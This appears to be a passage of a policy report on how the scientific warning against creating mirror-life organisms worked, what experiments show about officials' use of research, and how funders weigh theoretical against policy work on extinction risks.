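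Relman then worked with Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, and a growing group of researchers. In late 2023 and early 2024, they presented experts with the hypothesis that mirror cells would be an existential threat and asked them to refute it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had shared the 2019 grant, joined the group and changed her mind about the project. Glass did too, after a visit from Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy. Glass said he started "feeling ill" as they went through the arguments.

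So a philanthropic funder raised the question and paid for the first search, and university scientists tested the answer. Most of the 38 authors were laboratory scientists, in fields from plant disease to the construction of artificial cells. A few came from biosecurity or health policy, including Tom Inglesby, who directs a centre for health security at Johns Hopkins University, and Wilmot James, a former South African MP. Wagstaff was not a co-author. Sceptics would have found it easier to dismiss a warning from a funder's own staff than one from people who were giving up their own research goal.

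The cost of this work is less clear. The Sloan Foundation's grant page, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*, records support for a series of scientist-led discussions and names Wagstaff. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that neither the institute nor the staff involved received any funding for the research. Universities presumably kept paying most of the other authors. If so, donors got a lot of time from eminent people without paying their salaries, which they could not have done by hiring a think tank.

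### Four pages in *Science* and 299 in a repository

The group published a four-page article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report in Stanford University's digital repository on 12 December 2024. AMR.Solutions (2024), a newsletter on drug-resistant infections, links to a version of the article that cites the matching part of the report for each claim.

The *Science* paper and the long report suited different purposes. Glass says the scientists involved had been working separately. Chemists did not know how far biologists had got with artificial cells, biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, and neither group had consulted immunologists. *Science* is one of the few journals that all of them read. But four pages are too few to establish a claim about the whole living world. The long report let a plant scientist check the part about plants without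 trusting the authors. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh quotes one author, Sebastian Oehm, who says they had hoped somebody would find an error.

The journal's prestige must have helped, but it doesn't seem enough to explain what followed. The 1992 letter appeared in the same journal, and 27 years later an American government agency was paying people to work towards mirror cells. By 2024 the technology was closer, which made the warning more urgent. The warning was also backed by a detailed analysis, 16 members of national academies, and colleagues who had changed their minds.

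They had also prepared officials before publication. Relman briefed the White House, the National Security Agency and people in defence. Others met the two main American agencies that fund science, and Glass says the group also briefed the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and Brazilian funders, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass told Ornes. A few weeks before the article came out, Glass confidentially warned a security committee of synthetic biologists. *The New York Times* covered the story on the day of publication. *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, by Adamala and Glass, put the case to fellow biologists the same day.

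The public took little notice. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth, who had heard Glass's early warning, told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when it didn't come. This would have been a serious failure for a campaign like ControlAI's, but it mattered much less here because a small number of scientists and funders could stop work on mirror life by themselves.

### Meetings, statements and the lack of binding rules

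Some of the scientists helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that continues the work. Co-author James Smith leads the fund, whose donors include Coefficient Giving and the Sloan Foundation. The discussions that the article had promised for 2025 took place at Asilomar in California in February and at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June, and other organizations then responded.

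| Who responded | What they did | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 96 experts from more than 20 countries, by April 2025 | Called for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life | Expert opinion |
| British government's science office, 2025 | Held a round table of experts, which recommended preventing mirror organisms that can reproduce | Advice to government |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, 2025 | Recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms | Advice to UNESCO |
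| Germany's biological safety commission | Warned of serious risks from mirror bacteria, and supported further work on mirror molecules | Expert opinion |
| Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy | Said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms | Binding on their own grants |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association, February 2026 | Said jointly that nobody should ever create such organisms | Statement by policy groups |
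| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, March 2026 | Called for a global forum to define "red lines" | Advice to the UN |

None of these is a law. Ornes writes that UNESCO recommended the moratorium, but the recommendation came from an advisory committee, so it does not bind UNESCO's member states. The funders' decisions have more practical force, because a project this difficult would need a lot of money. But two foundations cannot stop a government from paying, and governments financed the earlier research. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) still thought there was more to do to "secure policy commitments". The following spring, Smith told Ornes that the challenge was to decide how much research to permit and who would enforce the rules.

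The responses are also less independent of one another than they look. The US National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) explains that the Dialogues Fund requested and sponsored their workshop. The fund also supported a meeting that two American universities ran for more than 125 people. At Carnegie, it provides the secretariat for an international group that is writing policy recommendations. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four co-chairs, two of whom, Wilmot James and Chenli Liu, signed the *Science* article. This is not improper, since somebody has to organise such meetings and the National Academies can disagree with a sponsor. But a donor should not count each event as a separate confirmation by outsiders who examined the evidence.

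A change in what scientists do would be better evidence than any statement. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Ireland (2026) reports that no known research group is still working to create mirror organisms, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. But several leading researchers gave up the goal while working on the report, so the private discussions that Relman and Szostak organised may have done more to stop the work than the article did. The article's main contribution was probably to make it harder for anyone else to start.

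### How large is the risk?

Not everyone accepts the warning. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, told *Scientific American* ("Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn") that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" in nature. They could not digest many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria live on. He also thought it was too early to raise the alarm, and later told Ornes that the danger was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says that mirror organisms are far beyond current science. Other critics point out that some sugars already occur in both forms, even in germs, and the immune system can recognise both.

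Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would find some food hard to use, but argue that many bacteria can grow on nutrients that have no handedness, and that having few predators could make up for the disadvantage. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh and another author, at first thought that antibodies would work against mirror bacteria, since the body can make them against any shape. Hand then realised that the problem would arise earlier, because the cells that detect an invader and trigger the immune response rely on handed molecules.

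The point about sugars is harder to settle by argument. Critics want experiments on how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules, and the *Science* paper suggests the same research, since it doesn't require a mirror organism. These experiments could show that some defences still work, but not what would happen in a forest or an ocean, which nobody can test safely.

Esvelt told Ornes that nobody has seriously challenged the claim that mirror life could destroy all other life. This is weaker support than it sounds, because few scientists have a reason to spend months refuting a danger that is at least a decade away. The paper has a better argument, that the benefits of mirror bacteria are so small that the risk does not have to be large to outweigh them, since chemists can make mirror molecules without the bacteria. Someone who thinks Ellington is probably right could still support a ban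 on creating the organisms, because very little would be lost if the fear proved mistaken.

### Where to draw the line

This argument is weaker for broader restrictions. The *Science* article recommends prohibiting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and having governments control a few of the most advanced components. It recommends no new limits on ordinary work with mirror molecules and says that most research on artificial cells should continue.

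The hardest cases lie in between. Adamala would stop research short of mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the structures that make a cell's proteins, because she thinks they would bring researchers too close to a living organism. Zhu and others want to develop them because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry can. Zhu thinks it is too early to call for a broad moratorium on early research, and would prefer general guidelines for all molecules and organisms with unnatural parts, mirror-image or not. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that participants at the meeting run by the two American universities discussed how rules could develop alongside the science "rather than debating whether such work should ever occur".

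However, a narrow ban may not be enough. Ireland reports that in late 2025 the Dialogues Fund warned that progress in neighbouring fields could make it easier for others to create mirror life. The UN's scientific advisers made a similar point in March 2026. If they are right, governments will have to consider limits on research that does have medical value, and those limits would hurt the scientists who do it.

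Funders are also preparing in case prevention fails. Coefficient Giving is looking for ways to protect people from breathing in germs that have spread throughout the environment, and gives mirror bacteria as an example. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) reported on a possible way to detect mirror life.

### Why this case was easier than most

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, someone working on the problem guessed that about ten people in the world were working on it full time. They also contrasted mirror life with AI and nuclear technology, which have large possible benefits as well as large risks. No company was selling mirror bacteria or had promised them to investors. The few scientists who would have built them could be persuaded one at a time, and the most prominent could give up the goal and continue most of their other work.

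AI differs in nearly all of these respects. Hinton and Bengio, who helped create the technology, backed California's SB 1047, much as Adamala and Glass spoke out against mirror life. But some of the world's richest companies opposed the bill, and it failed. Warnings from insiders evidently have less influence when other insiders expect to make a lot of money.

The history of genetic engineering gives more reason for hope. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the new technique of moving genes between species, which already had many supporters. They agreed to limit their own research until there were safety rules, and the US National Institutes of Health issued them in June 1976. But Luis Campos, a historian of science, told Ornes that the meeting was "incredibly messy", and that the scientists began to set guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability.

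Mirror life was easy to oppose because it was expensive, difficult to make and of little use, but for the same reasons it might never have attracted enough money for anyone to finish it. This makes it harder to say how much the warning achieved. The technical report argues instead that well-meaning research would probably have led to mirror life eventually if nobody had objected. The 2019 grant supports this view, since scientists and a government agency were willing to begin simply because the project was interesting. Open Philanthropy's early question was therefore probably worth far more than it cost, even if there was only a small chance that anyone would have created mirror life. A funder who wants to repeat the result should look for technologies at the same early stage, before companies and careers depend on them, and ask the people who would build them to help look for the dangers.

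## Experiments on how officials use research

The scientists who warned about mirror life briefed several governments before they published, but nobody knows what those governments would have done without the briefings. Economists can answer this kind of question for ordinary policies by giving research findings to randomly chosen officials and comparing what they do with what other officials do.

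### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

The best experiment of this kind took place in Brazil, where elected mayors have wide powers over local policy. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with a national association of municipalities that held a convention for mayors in late 2016. They invited a random 881 of the study's 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. The presenter explained what an impact evaluation is and described trials of tax reminder letters. In Peru, for example, a simple reminder had raised compliance by 10%, and one that also said most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. The mayors also got a written summary and a model letter.

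About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 31.7% were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

The mayors who came may have been keener on collecting taxes to begin with, so comparing them with everyone else would be misleading. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, and attributed the whole difference to the ones who attended. The difference between the full groups was just under four points, so one more municipality sent reminders for about every 26 mayors invited, or every ten who attended. The estimated effect of attending is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could be anything from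 about zero to 21 points.

Tax officials reported much the same increase as the mayors, which makes it less likely that mayors were just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear. It is harder to know which part of the session worked, because besides giving mayors evidence, it drew their attention to unpaid taxes, gave them a letter they could copy, and carried the names of Harvard and Columbia. Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

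The same team also tested whether officials wanted research at all. At later conferences, it gave 764 officials, nearly half of them mayors, 100 tickets each in a lottery for a trip to the United States. They could give up tickets to learn what a trial of an early childhood programme had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36, and 99% offered something. The tickets were their own, so this doesn't show that they would spend a town's budget on research, but it suggests that they were curious about the findings.

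Officials who saw a result gave it about a third of the weight in their new estimate and their earlier opinion two thirds. Someone who expected a programme to raise test scores by 0.4 standard deviations, and then read that it had raised them by 0.1, would typically end up at about 0.3. Just over a quarter reported no change, though some may have changed their estimate by too little for the questionnaire to record.

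### Why American cities dropped messages that worked

The Brazilian mayors heard about trials in other places. A city that runs its own trial should find the result easier to use, because its staff helped design the policy and have already dealt with any legal or political objections. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examined what happened after 73 such trials in 30 American cities. The cities had worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve public services, to redesign letters, emails and texts that asked people to do things like pay an overdue bill or turn up for a police entrance exam. On average, the new messages raised the share who did so by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15%.

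Two to six years later, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every city department involved which messages it had sent since. The departments had used a tested message in only 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

| Trials compared | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Best message did not help / helped, but perhaps by chance / clearly helped | 25% / 25% / 30% |
| Smallest / middle / largest third of effects | 17% / 28% / 38% |
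| City's contact for the trial had left / was still there | 19% / 33% |
| Smaller / larger cities | 22% / 32% |
| City had not sent such a message before / had already been sending one | 12% / 67% |

Only the last difference is too large to put down to chance. Before the results came out, 118 researchers, officials and others predicted a gap of 11 points between new and existing messages, but the real gap was 55. Cities even dropped two new messages that had raised the response by more than 20 points.

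DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A yearly tax letter already has a budget, a date and somebody whose job it is to send it, so changing the wording is easy. A new letter needs someone to take on an extra task, and when cities did not adopt a new message, they sent nothing. The gap was just as large for emails and other online messages, so postage does not explain it. It also remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city, which rules out differences in the quality of city governments, and in every other check they tried. However, the researchers did not randomly assign which cities had existing letters, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the Brazilian experiment.

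Evidence seems to have mattered more where a routine already existed. Cities tried to improve 21 existing messages, and they adopted 90% of the changes that had clearly worked and 45% of the others. The sample is small, but the results suggest that officials use good evidence when using it is easy.

DellaVigna and colleagues also asked city staff what would help them adopt a successful message. Staff ranked support from their leaders first, and rated reminders and stronger evidence as the least helpful. Similarly, an earlier study of 41 projects funded by the American aid agency found that those using an existing distribution network were three times as likely to spread widely, although they may also have been cheaper.

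### How officials read a study

Officials may also misread the evidence they get. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports an experiment with 400 policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, run at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the two banks' headquarters and by video call. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment and said how sure they were, then saw new results and did the same again. The experimenters randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and how wide the margin of error was. Vivalt also directed GPI.

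Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, although they knew less about the programmes. Participants in general changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news, and paid too little attention to the margin of error. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after seeing six studies, a typical participant would put the effect at 4.5 percentage points, while someone who weighed the evidence correctly would put it at 4.1. The participant's range of uncertainty would also be 31% too narrow.

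These biases are not firmly established. The neglect of margins of error was statistically significant in only one of three main tests, and the Brazilian officials showed no preference for good news. But they did underrate large studies. Although a Colombian trial had 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, they gave it no more extra weight than a trial twice as large would have deserved.

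People may also be more careful when money is involved. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 participants to divide a small amount of real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research. Those who saw a wider margin of error gave 8 percentage points less to cash transfers, and most of the difference went to research.

Officials also respond weakly to the size of a programme's benefits. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, found that when a programme had 10% more impact, American federal officials valued it only about 3.3% more. The sample was 192 employees of 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Experience with evaluations did not help, according to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* Officials responded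 more strongly when they were given two simple aids, one that showed programmes side by side and one that combined several features of their impact into a single figure. With this help, they valued a programme with 10% more impact about 5.3% more. A think tank could do the same in a briefing at almost no cost.

In the newest experiment, run in November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (*What policymakers want*, 2026) showed 1,713 American city and county employees pairs of invented programmes that differed in many ways at once, and asked which, if any, they would recommend. Employees were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Favourable politics added 9 points, and being able to use existing staff, budgets or programmes added 5. Increasing the number of people in the study from 20 to 5,000 added only 3. Evidence from a randomised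 experiment rather than a focus group added 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants also thought that studies with large effects were more reliable, even though the studies were otherwise identical. A large effect was over 10 points more persuasive when expressed as a percentage change than in percentage points, so "50% more" would be more persuasive than "up from 10% to 15%", although both describe the same result. Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and their choices had no consequences, so the exact figures may not hold for other officials. But the weak response to the quality of evidence fits what happened in the American cities.

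### Does delivery matter as much as discovery?

Think tanks such as CLTR could use these results to argue that getting research to officials matters as much as doing it. Some of the trials of tax reminders were years old by 2016, yet about two thirds of the Brazilian municipalities without an invitation still sent no reminders. In the American cities, adopting every message that worked would have improved outcomes by an average of 2.7 percentage points, but the cities gained only 0.89. Achieving half of the improvement they missed would have doubled the benefit without any new research.

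These experiments don't show that telling officials about research matters as much as the research itself, because none compared a dollar spent on one with a dollar spent on the other. The presentations in Brazil also depended on trials that had already been done. In about a fifth of the American trials, no version of the message helped, so good delivery would only have spread ineffective messages further.

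If officials barely distinguish a randomised experiment from a focus group, a skilled adviser can probably persuade them with a weak finding almost as easily as with a strong one. Someone else, such as academic referees or outside critics, therefore has to check the research before officials see it. None of the experiments varied who delivered the findings, so they don't show whether a minister would trust a professor more than a think tank, which Hjort and colleagues list as an open question.

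The American results are more informative about what kind of delivery works. CLTR's comments on the Cabinet Office's draft risk assessments resemble a change to a letter that a city already sends, because officials were going to finish the assessments anyway. CSER's bill on future generations was more like a new mailing, because it would have given the government new duties. This suggests that advisers should look for an existing process that could include their proposal. If there isn't one, they should ask early who would run and pay for a new one, since a published report seldom settles either question.

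### From tax letters to extinction

Reminder letters are among the easiest policies for a researcher to promote. They cost little, offend hardly anyone and bring in money for the mayor to spend. Proposals to reduce extinction risk usually cost money now and may threaten powerful companies. A Brazilian mayor can also order a letter without asking many people, while a British minister may need the Treasury, other departments and Parliament to agree. The effect of ten percentage points for a tax letter is therefore probably close to the most that a single briefing could achieve, and the effect for a ban on superintelligence would be much smaller.

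Extinction risks also lack the kind of evidence that moved officials most. Nobody can run a trial comparing worlds that regulate AI with worlds that do not. Advocates can offer only estimates based on judgement, such as Shulman and Thornley's fall in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Officials might dismiss such a number because nobody has measured it. Or they might trust the reasoning behind it because billions of lives are at stake, much as Spohn's participants trusted studies with large effects. The experiments don't show which reaction is more common.

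Experience will not correct officials' mistakes about extinction risks either. A city that stops sending a good letter can at least see that more bills go unpaid, but a government will probably see nothing happen whether it ignores a small risk of extinction or has just prevented a catastrophe. In Vivalt and Coville's calculations, biased officials were still wrong after 50 studies of the same programme, and for most extinction risks there will never be even one such study.

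Parts of the work can be tested in trials. Hospitals can test whether metagenomics detects an unfamiliar germ sooner than ordinary methods, and data centre staff can rehearse a shutdown. Campaigners could also test their own briefings as Hjort and colleagues did, by choosing at random who gets one, but they would struggle to find enough people. Repeating the Brazilian design with Britain's 650 MPs would give a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so an effect of 10 points could easily be due to chance. It would be better to include only MPs who had already agreed to a meeting, and brief a randomly chosen half of them a few months after the rest. No experiment of this kind would work for the handful of civil servants who draft a biosecurity strategy.

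## How funders can compare theory with policy work

Funders have to choose between theoretical and policy work without trial evidence, because nobody can run a trial on extinction. Most rely on judgement and say little about how they reached it. A few have published their reasons, and some donors and volunteers have compared organisations more systematically, but none has found a common unit for measuring the value of a journal paper and a meeting with a minister.

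### What the large funders have explained

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) is probably the most detailed public explanation of a grant in this field. It gives the case for the grant and Nick Beckstead's doubts about it. Beckstead thought that Bostrom was unusually original, that FHI's researchers had broad knowledge and shared the values of effective altruism, and that no other group had a similar record on strategic questions about AI. FHI was also "shovel-ready", meaning that it could use money at once, but three years later Oxford stopped it from hiring.

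The explanation ends with six questions for Open Philanthropy to ask later, such as whom FHI had hired, what its most important research was and whether the larger reserves had been useful. None is about whether a government or company had made a different decision because of FHI. The questions were reasonable for a theoretical institute, but the answers would not help anyone choose between FHI and a group like CLTR.

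Open Philanthropy said less about its later and larger grants. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), which announced up to £13.4 million, lists the grant's purposes but gives no case for or against it. *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* (2018) similarly lists what £2.4 million over five years would fund, including three junior research fellows, two operations staff, a bigger office, visitors and seminars. A committee handled the next grant to GPI, $3.3 million in 2020, and Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the members' judgements. Four of its awards to GPI total $12.8 million, and outsiders can see what the money was for but not why it would do more good there than at a policy group. Staff at both institutes reviewed the announcements before publication, which probably made any criticism milder.

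Coefficient Giving, as the funder is now called, still gives far more to research than to lobbying. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, a 2026 forum post, counted 158 grants from its AI fund in 2025 and found only three for policy work. A commenter listed several policy grants of over $1 million that the count had missed, including one to GovAI and one for advocacy on global catastrophic risks. The author admitted that searching for the word "policy" was a poor method, but replied that all these groups seemed to be charities, which can do only limited lobbying. The one large exception the author found was $3 million in 2024 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies Congress. The author thinks Coefficient worries that backing groups that fight particular companies would hurt its reputation.

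Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund is more willing to pay for outspoken work. According to *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025), it offered to match that year's donations to MIRI up to $1.3 million. It also offered up to $900,000 for Palisade Research, which shows policymakers what AI systems can do in a cyberattack. Longview Philanthropy has funded both Forethought and GovAI, so it evidently considers both theory and policy research worth supporting.

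Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, had seven recommendations in AI policy by late 2024. The donor and researcher Michael Dickens also wanted to fund AI policy and reviewed much the same field in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024). The three groups he liked least were all among the seven. Since evaluators who agree that policy matters can disagree this much about who does it well, donors should read an evaluator's reasons before following its recommendations.

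### Judging organisations by their output

Each year for several years, a volunteer who writes as Larks read that year's AI safety research by organisation and compared it with what each had spent. Larks also compared reserves with budgets to see who needed money soonest. In one of the earlier reviews, Larks singled out the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for producing so much on about a tenth of the budget of its peers, but admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". Larks made the final choice by subjectively weighing output against resources.

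This method favours organisations that spend carefully, and the work is assessed by someone who has no grant to defend. But it measures what an organisation achieved per pound on average, while a donor needs to know what it would do with additional money. An institute whose best work comes from one salaried professor will score very well but may have little use for more money. The method also misses most direct policy work because that work is private.

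The reviews stopped after 2021, and nobody has replaced them. In *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee (2023) asked why the field had nothing like GiveWell, which ranks charities that help the world's poorest people. Larks replied that the reviews had become "a huge amount of somewhat painful work" and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Gavin later surveyed the same field in *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, but stated that the survey was not mainly meant to direct donations.

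In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), Nuño Sempere tried to find out what a numerical ranking would require. For each organisation, Sempere listed the questions someone would have to answer, such as how likely the relevant catastrophe is and whether the staff are competent. The answers would then have to be converted into a common unit, which Sempere did not do. Sempere warned readers not to base real decisions on the results. An earlier review by Sempere, covering 24 grants, had contained two serious mistakes and about six minor ones.

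A model's results can depend heavily on the estimates put into it. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters had a model that gave about 95% confidence that extra money would do more good in its own field than in AI safety. Sempere kept the structure but used different estimates and got about 50%. For the first $100 million spent on the field, the figure fell from about 60% to 15%, which Sempere thought was too low. The model was still useful because it showed which estimates the two sides disagreed about.

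Sempere looked through the past work of researchers at Cambridge's CSER and judged that about five were doing valuable work from a longtermist point of view, four were uncertain and 14 were "unaligned or unproductive". Commenters called this assessment "almost unfairly subjective". The count measures how far CSER's researchers share Sempere's priorities, and a donor who cares about volcanoes or climate change might reach the opposite result.

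The parliamentary group for future generations did much better. It spent only about $40,000 in 2020, on one full-time employee. It had built a network of 75 parliamentarians and helped persuade the House of Lords to set up a one-year inquiry into how Britain prepares for risks. The group admitted that it had not yet changed government policy, but Sempere thought it would be ready to act when somebody had a good proposal.

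CSER's people set up this group and ran it for its first year. A donor who scores the two separately will credit the group for work that CSER made possible and conclude that CSER achieves little. The same mistake could make theory look worse than policy work in general, because theorists contribute first and someone else usually finishes the work.

### The argument for paying advocates first

Dickens once gave money to GPI so that its philosophers could work out which causes matter most. In 2024 Dickens decided that this research, however valuable, had almost no chance of answering such hard questions before AI matched human abilities. Dickens put preventing extinction first, and thought policy work looked more promising than technical alignment research.

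Dickens illustrated the second judgement with a rough model that compares donating to voting. A vote changes an election only if the result would otherwise be a tie, and a donation to alignment research is decisive only if total spending would otherwise fall just short of what a solution costs. Dickens guessed that a solution would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. If both guesses were nearly right, a donation would be useless. But both could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, so the true figures might be close enough for a little extra money to matter.

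With Dickens's inputs, a dollar spent on policy did about three times as much good as a dollar spent on research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio to more than a thousand. If the chance of solving alignment without government action was close to 50%, research did more good per dollar. Dickens had chosen policy before building the model, and said that a different answer would have meant changing the model. The model therefore explains a belief rather than testing it. It also compares policy with engineering research, so it doesn't directly measure the value of GPI's kind of philosophy.

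A simpler argument for funding policy advocacy is that few people do it. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps*, Dickens's 2025 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, puts the American ratio at 3.6 to one. The essay argues that governments already have good proposals that they have not adopted. One would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, which the United States still does not require.

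The essay also criticises how funders think about duplication. In research, a second paper with the same result is worth less than the first. Persuasion works differently, because people seldom change their minds after one conversation. The essay cites a study in which long, personal doorstep conversations moved attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A minister may need to hear a warning from several groups that appear independent, so a funder may be wrong to reject a third group because two others already cover the subject.

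The essay's author discloses an interest, since CeSIA does this kind of work. The ratio of researchers to advocates is weaker evidence than either author suggests, because nobody knows the right ratio, and one lobbyist can use the work of many researchers. If officials find it hard to tell good evidence from bad, as the experiments suggest, more advocates will also mean more effective advocacy for bad ideas. The point about proposals that governments have not adopted is stronger, because a funder can check it. If a good bill has no sponsor, another paper on the subject will probably not lead to one.

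Evaluators also tend to judge policy groups by what they can read. Dickens spent one or two hours on each organisation and was unimpressed by CLTR's reports. The best of them recommended that AI companies give risk specialists a "challenger" role, while Dickens thought the specialists should be able to veto a dangerous release. That objection to the report is fair, but CLTR's main product is advice to officials, who might ask for less of it if the think tank publicly demanded a veto.

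### Would the gift change anything?

A donor has to estimate the counterfactual impact of the gift as well as that of the organisation. If another funder would have filled an excellent institute's funding gap, the gift mainly leaves that funder with more to spend elsewhere. Beckstead saw this problem at FHI, where other donors already paid for Bostrom's research. Matching offers can mislead donors similarly. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund promises MIRI a dollar for each dollar from the public, a donor causes $2 of spending only if the fund would otherwise have kept its dollar or used it less well.

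Unspent money is easier to check. After the 2017 grant, FHI's free reserves covered about sixteen months of spending, which is a sensible amount. But a large balance may also mean that an organisation cannot hire. Open Philanthropy recommended another $3.1 million for FHI's early-career researchers in 2021, the year after Oxford froze FHI's hiring. Perhaps it expected the freeze to end soon. A funder can avoid such surprises by asking how long the last three appointments took and who outside the institute had to approve them, and by paying in instalments as people start work.

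The risk of harm usually counts against policy work. When Open Philanthropy helped found Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it worried that drawing officials' attention to AI could lead to premature and harmful regulation. Sempere read seven statements that people linked to the centre had made to Congress and a federal commission, and found most of them careful, but could not tell whether they had affected policy. For the parliamentary group, Sempere considered the danger of "poisoning the well", where a clumsy first approach makes politicians less willing to listen later, but was more concerned that a mediocre group might fill a niche and discourage a better one from starting.

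Dickens replies that nobody can get a policy adopted without advocating for it at some point, so the risk is a reason to wait only if waiting reduces it. Dickens had also reviewed studies of protests and found that peaceful ones tend to raise public support, although many people expect the opposite. This is only indirect evidence about briefings for ministers, which are a different activity.

Theory can do harm too, though funders seem to worry about that less than about harm from policy work. Dickens thinks that talk of AI's future importance encouraged people to build it. Nobody can withdraw an idea once others have taken it up, whereas a legislature can amend or repeal a bad law it has passed.

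### What the law lets donors pay for

In the United States, the rules depend mainly on an organisation's tax status. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may do some lobbying but must stay out of election campaigns. Many choose a rule that lets them use 20% of their first $500,000 of spending for lobbying and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A "social welfare" organisation under section 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit, but its donors get no tax deduction.

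The tax rules count only attempts to influence legislation as lobbying, so much of what policy groups do is exempt. A charity can brief an agency about a regulation, publish a balanced analysis of a bill, or give technical advice when a congressional committee asks for it in writing. A group like CLTR would seldom come near the limit, but one like ControlAI, which drafts bills and asks legislators to back them, would reach it quickly.

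The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets a charity campaign to change the law if this serves its charitable purpose, but the charity cannot exist purely to change the law and must not support a political party. Organisations that aren't charities can campaign as they like, although any group that spends more than a set amount on influencing voters before an election has to register.

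| Recipient | Lobbying for a law | Tax relief for donors | Money from foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| American charity, including most universities | Limited | Yes | Yes, but private foundations may not earmark it for lobbying |
| American social welfare organisation | No cap | No | Rarely, and not for lobbying |
| British charity, including universities | Allowed if it serves the charity's purpose and is not its only aim | Yes | Yes |
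| British campaign group that is not a charity | No limit under charity law | No | Only for charitable work, if the foundation is a charity |

Under these rules, private foundations, company matching schemes and most donor-advised funds (accounts holding money for which the donor has already taken a tax deduction) cannot pay for unlimited lobbying. Most of Dickens's donation money is in such a fund, so Dickens had to consider political groups separately. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* concludes that individuals should give to these groups because institutions can't. It notes that the AI industry spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the largest safety group of this type spent $310,000. That compares a whole industry with one organisation, but adding the other safety groups would still leave a large difference.

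The post also calculates the cost of losing the tax deduction. Under the 2026 rules, an American with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity gets no deduction for the first $25,000 (0.5% of income). The other $975,000 saves 35% in federal tax, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. For the same cost, a lobbying group would get about a third less than the charity, so it has to do roughly 1.5 times as much good per dollar to be the better choice. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 would get no deduction either way, so they can ignore the difference.

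A commenter doubted that tax status was the main obstacle. MIRI, Palisade and several other charities also campaign, and the commenter thought most of them were short of money too, because large funders dislike outspoken advocacy whatever the organization's legal form. If so, a donor who wants the tax deduction can still help by giving to one of these charities.

### A worked example

An invented example can show how neglect and delay favor different kinds of work. Let T be the money spent on theory and P the money spent on policy work, and suppose that together they produce a value of T^0.3 × P^0.7. Nobody has measured these exponents.

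Because the two terms are multiplied, theory achieves nothing if nobody does policy work, and officials have nothing worth adopting if nobody does theory. The powers determine how strongly the value responds to each kind of spending. Spending 10% more on theory raises the value by about 3%, and spending 10% more on policy raises it by about 7%.

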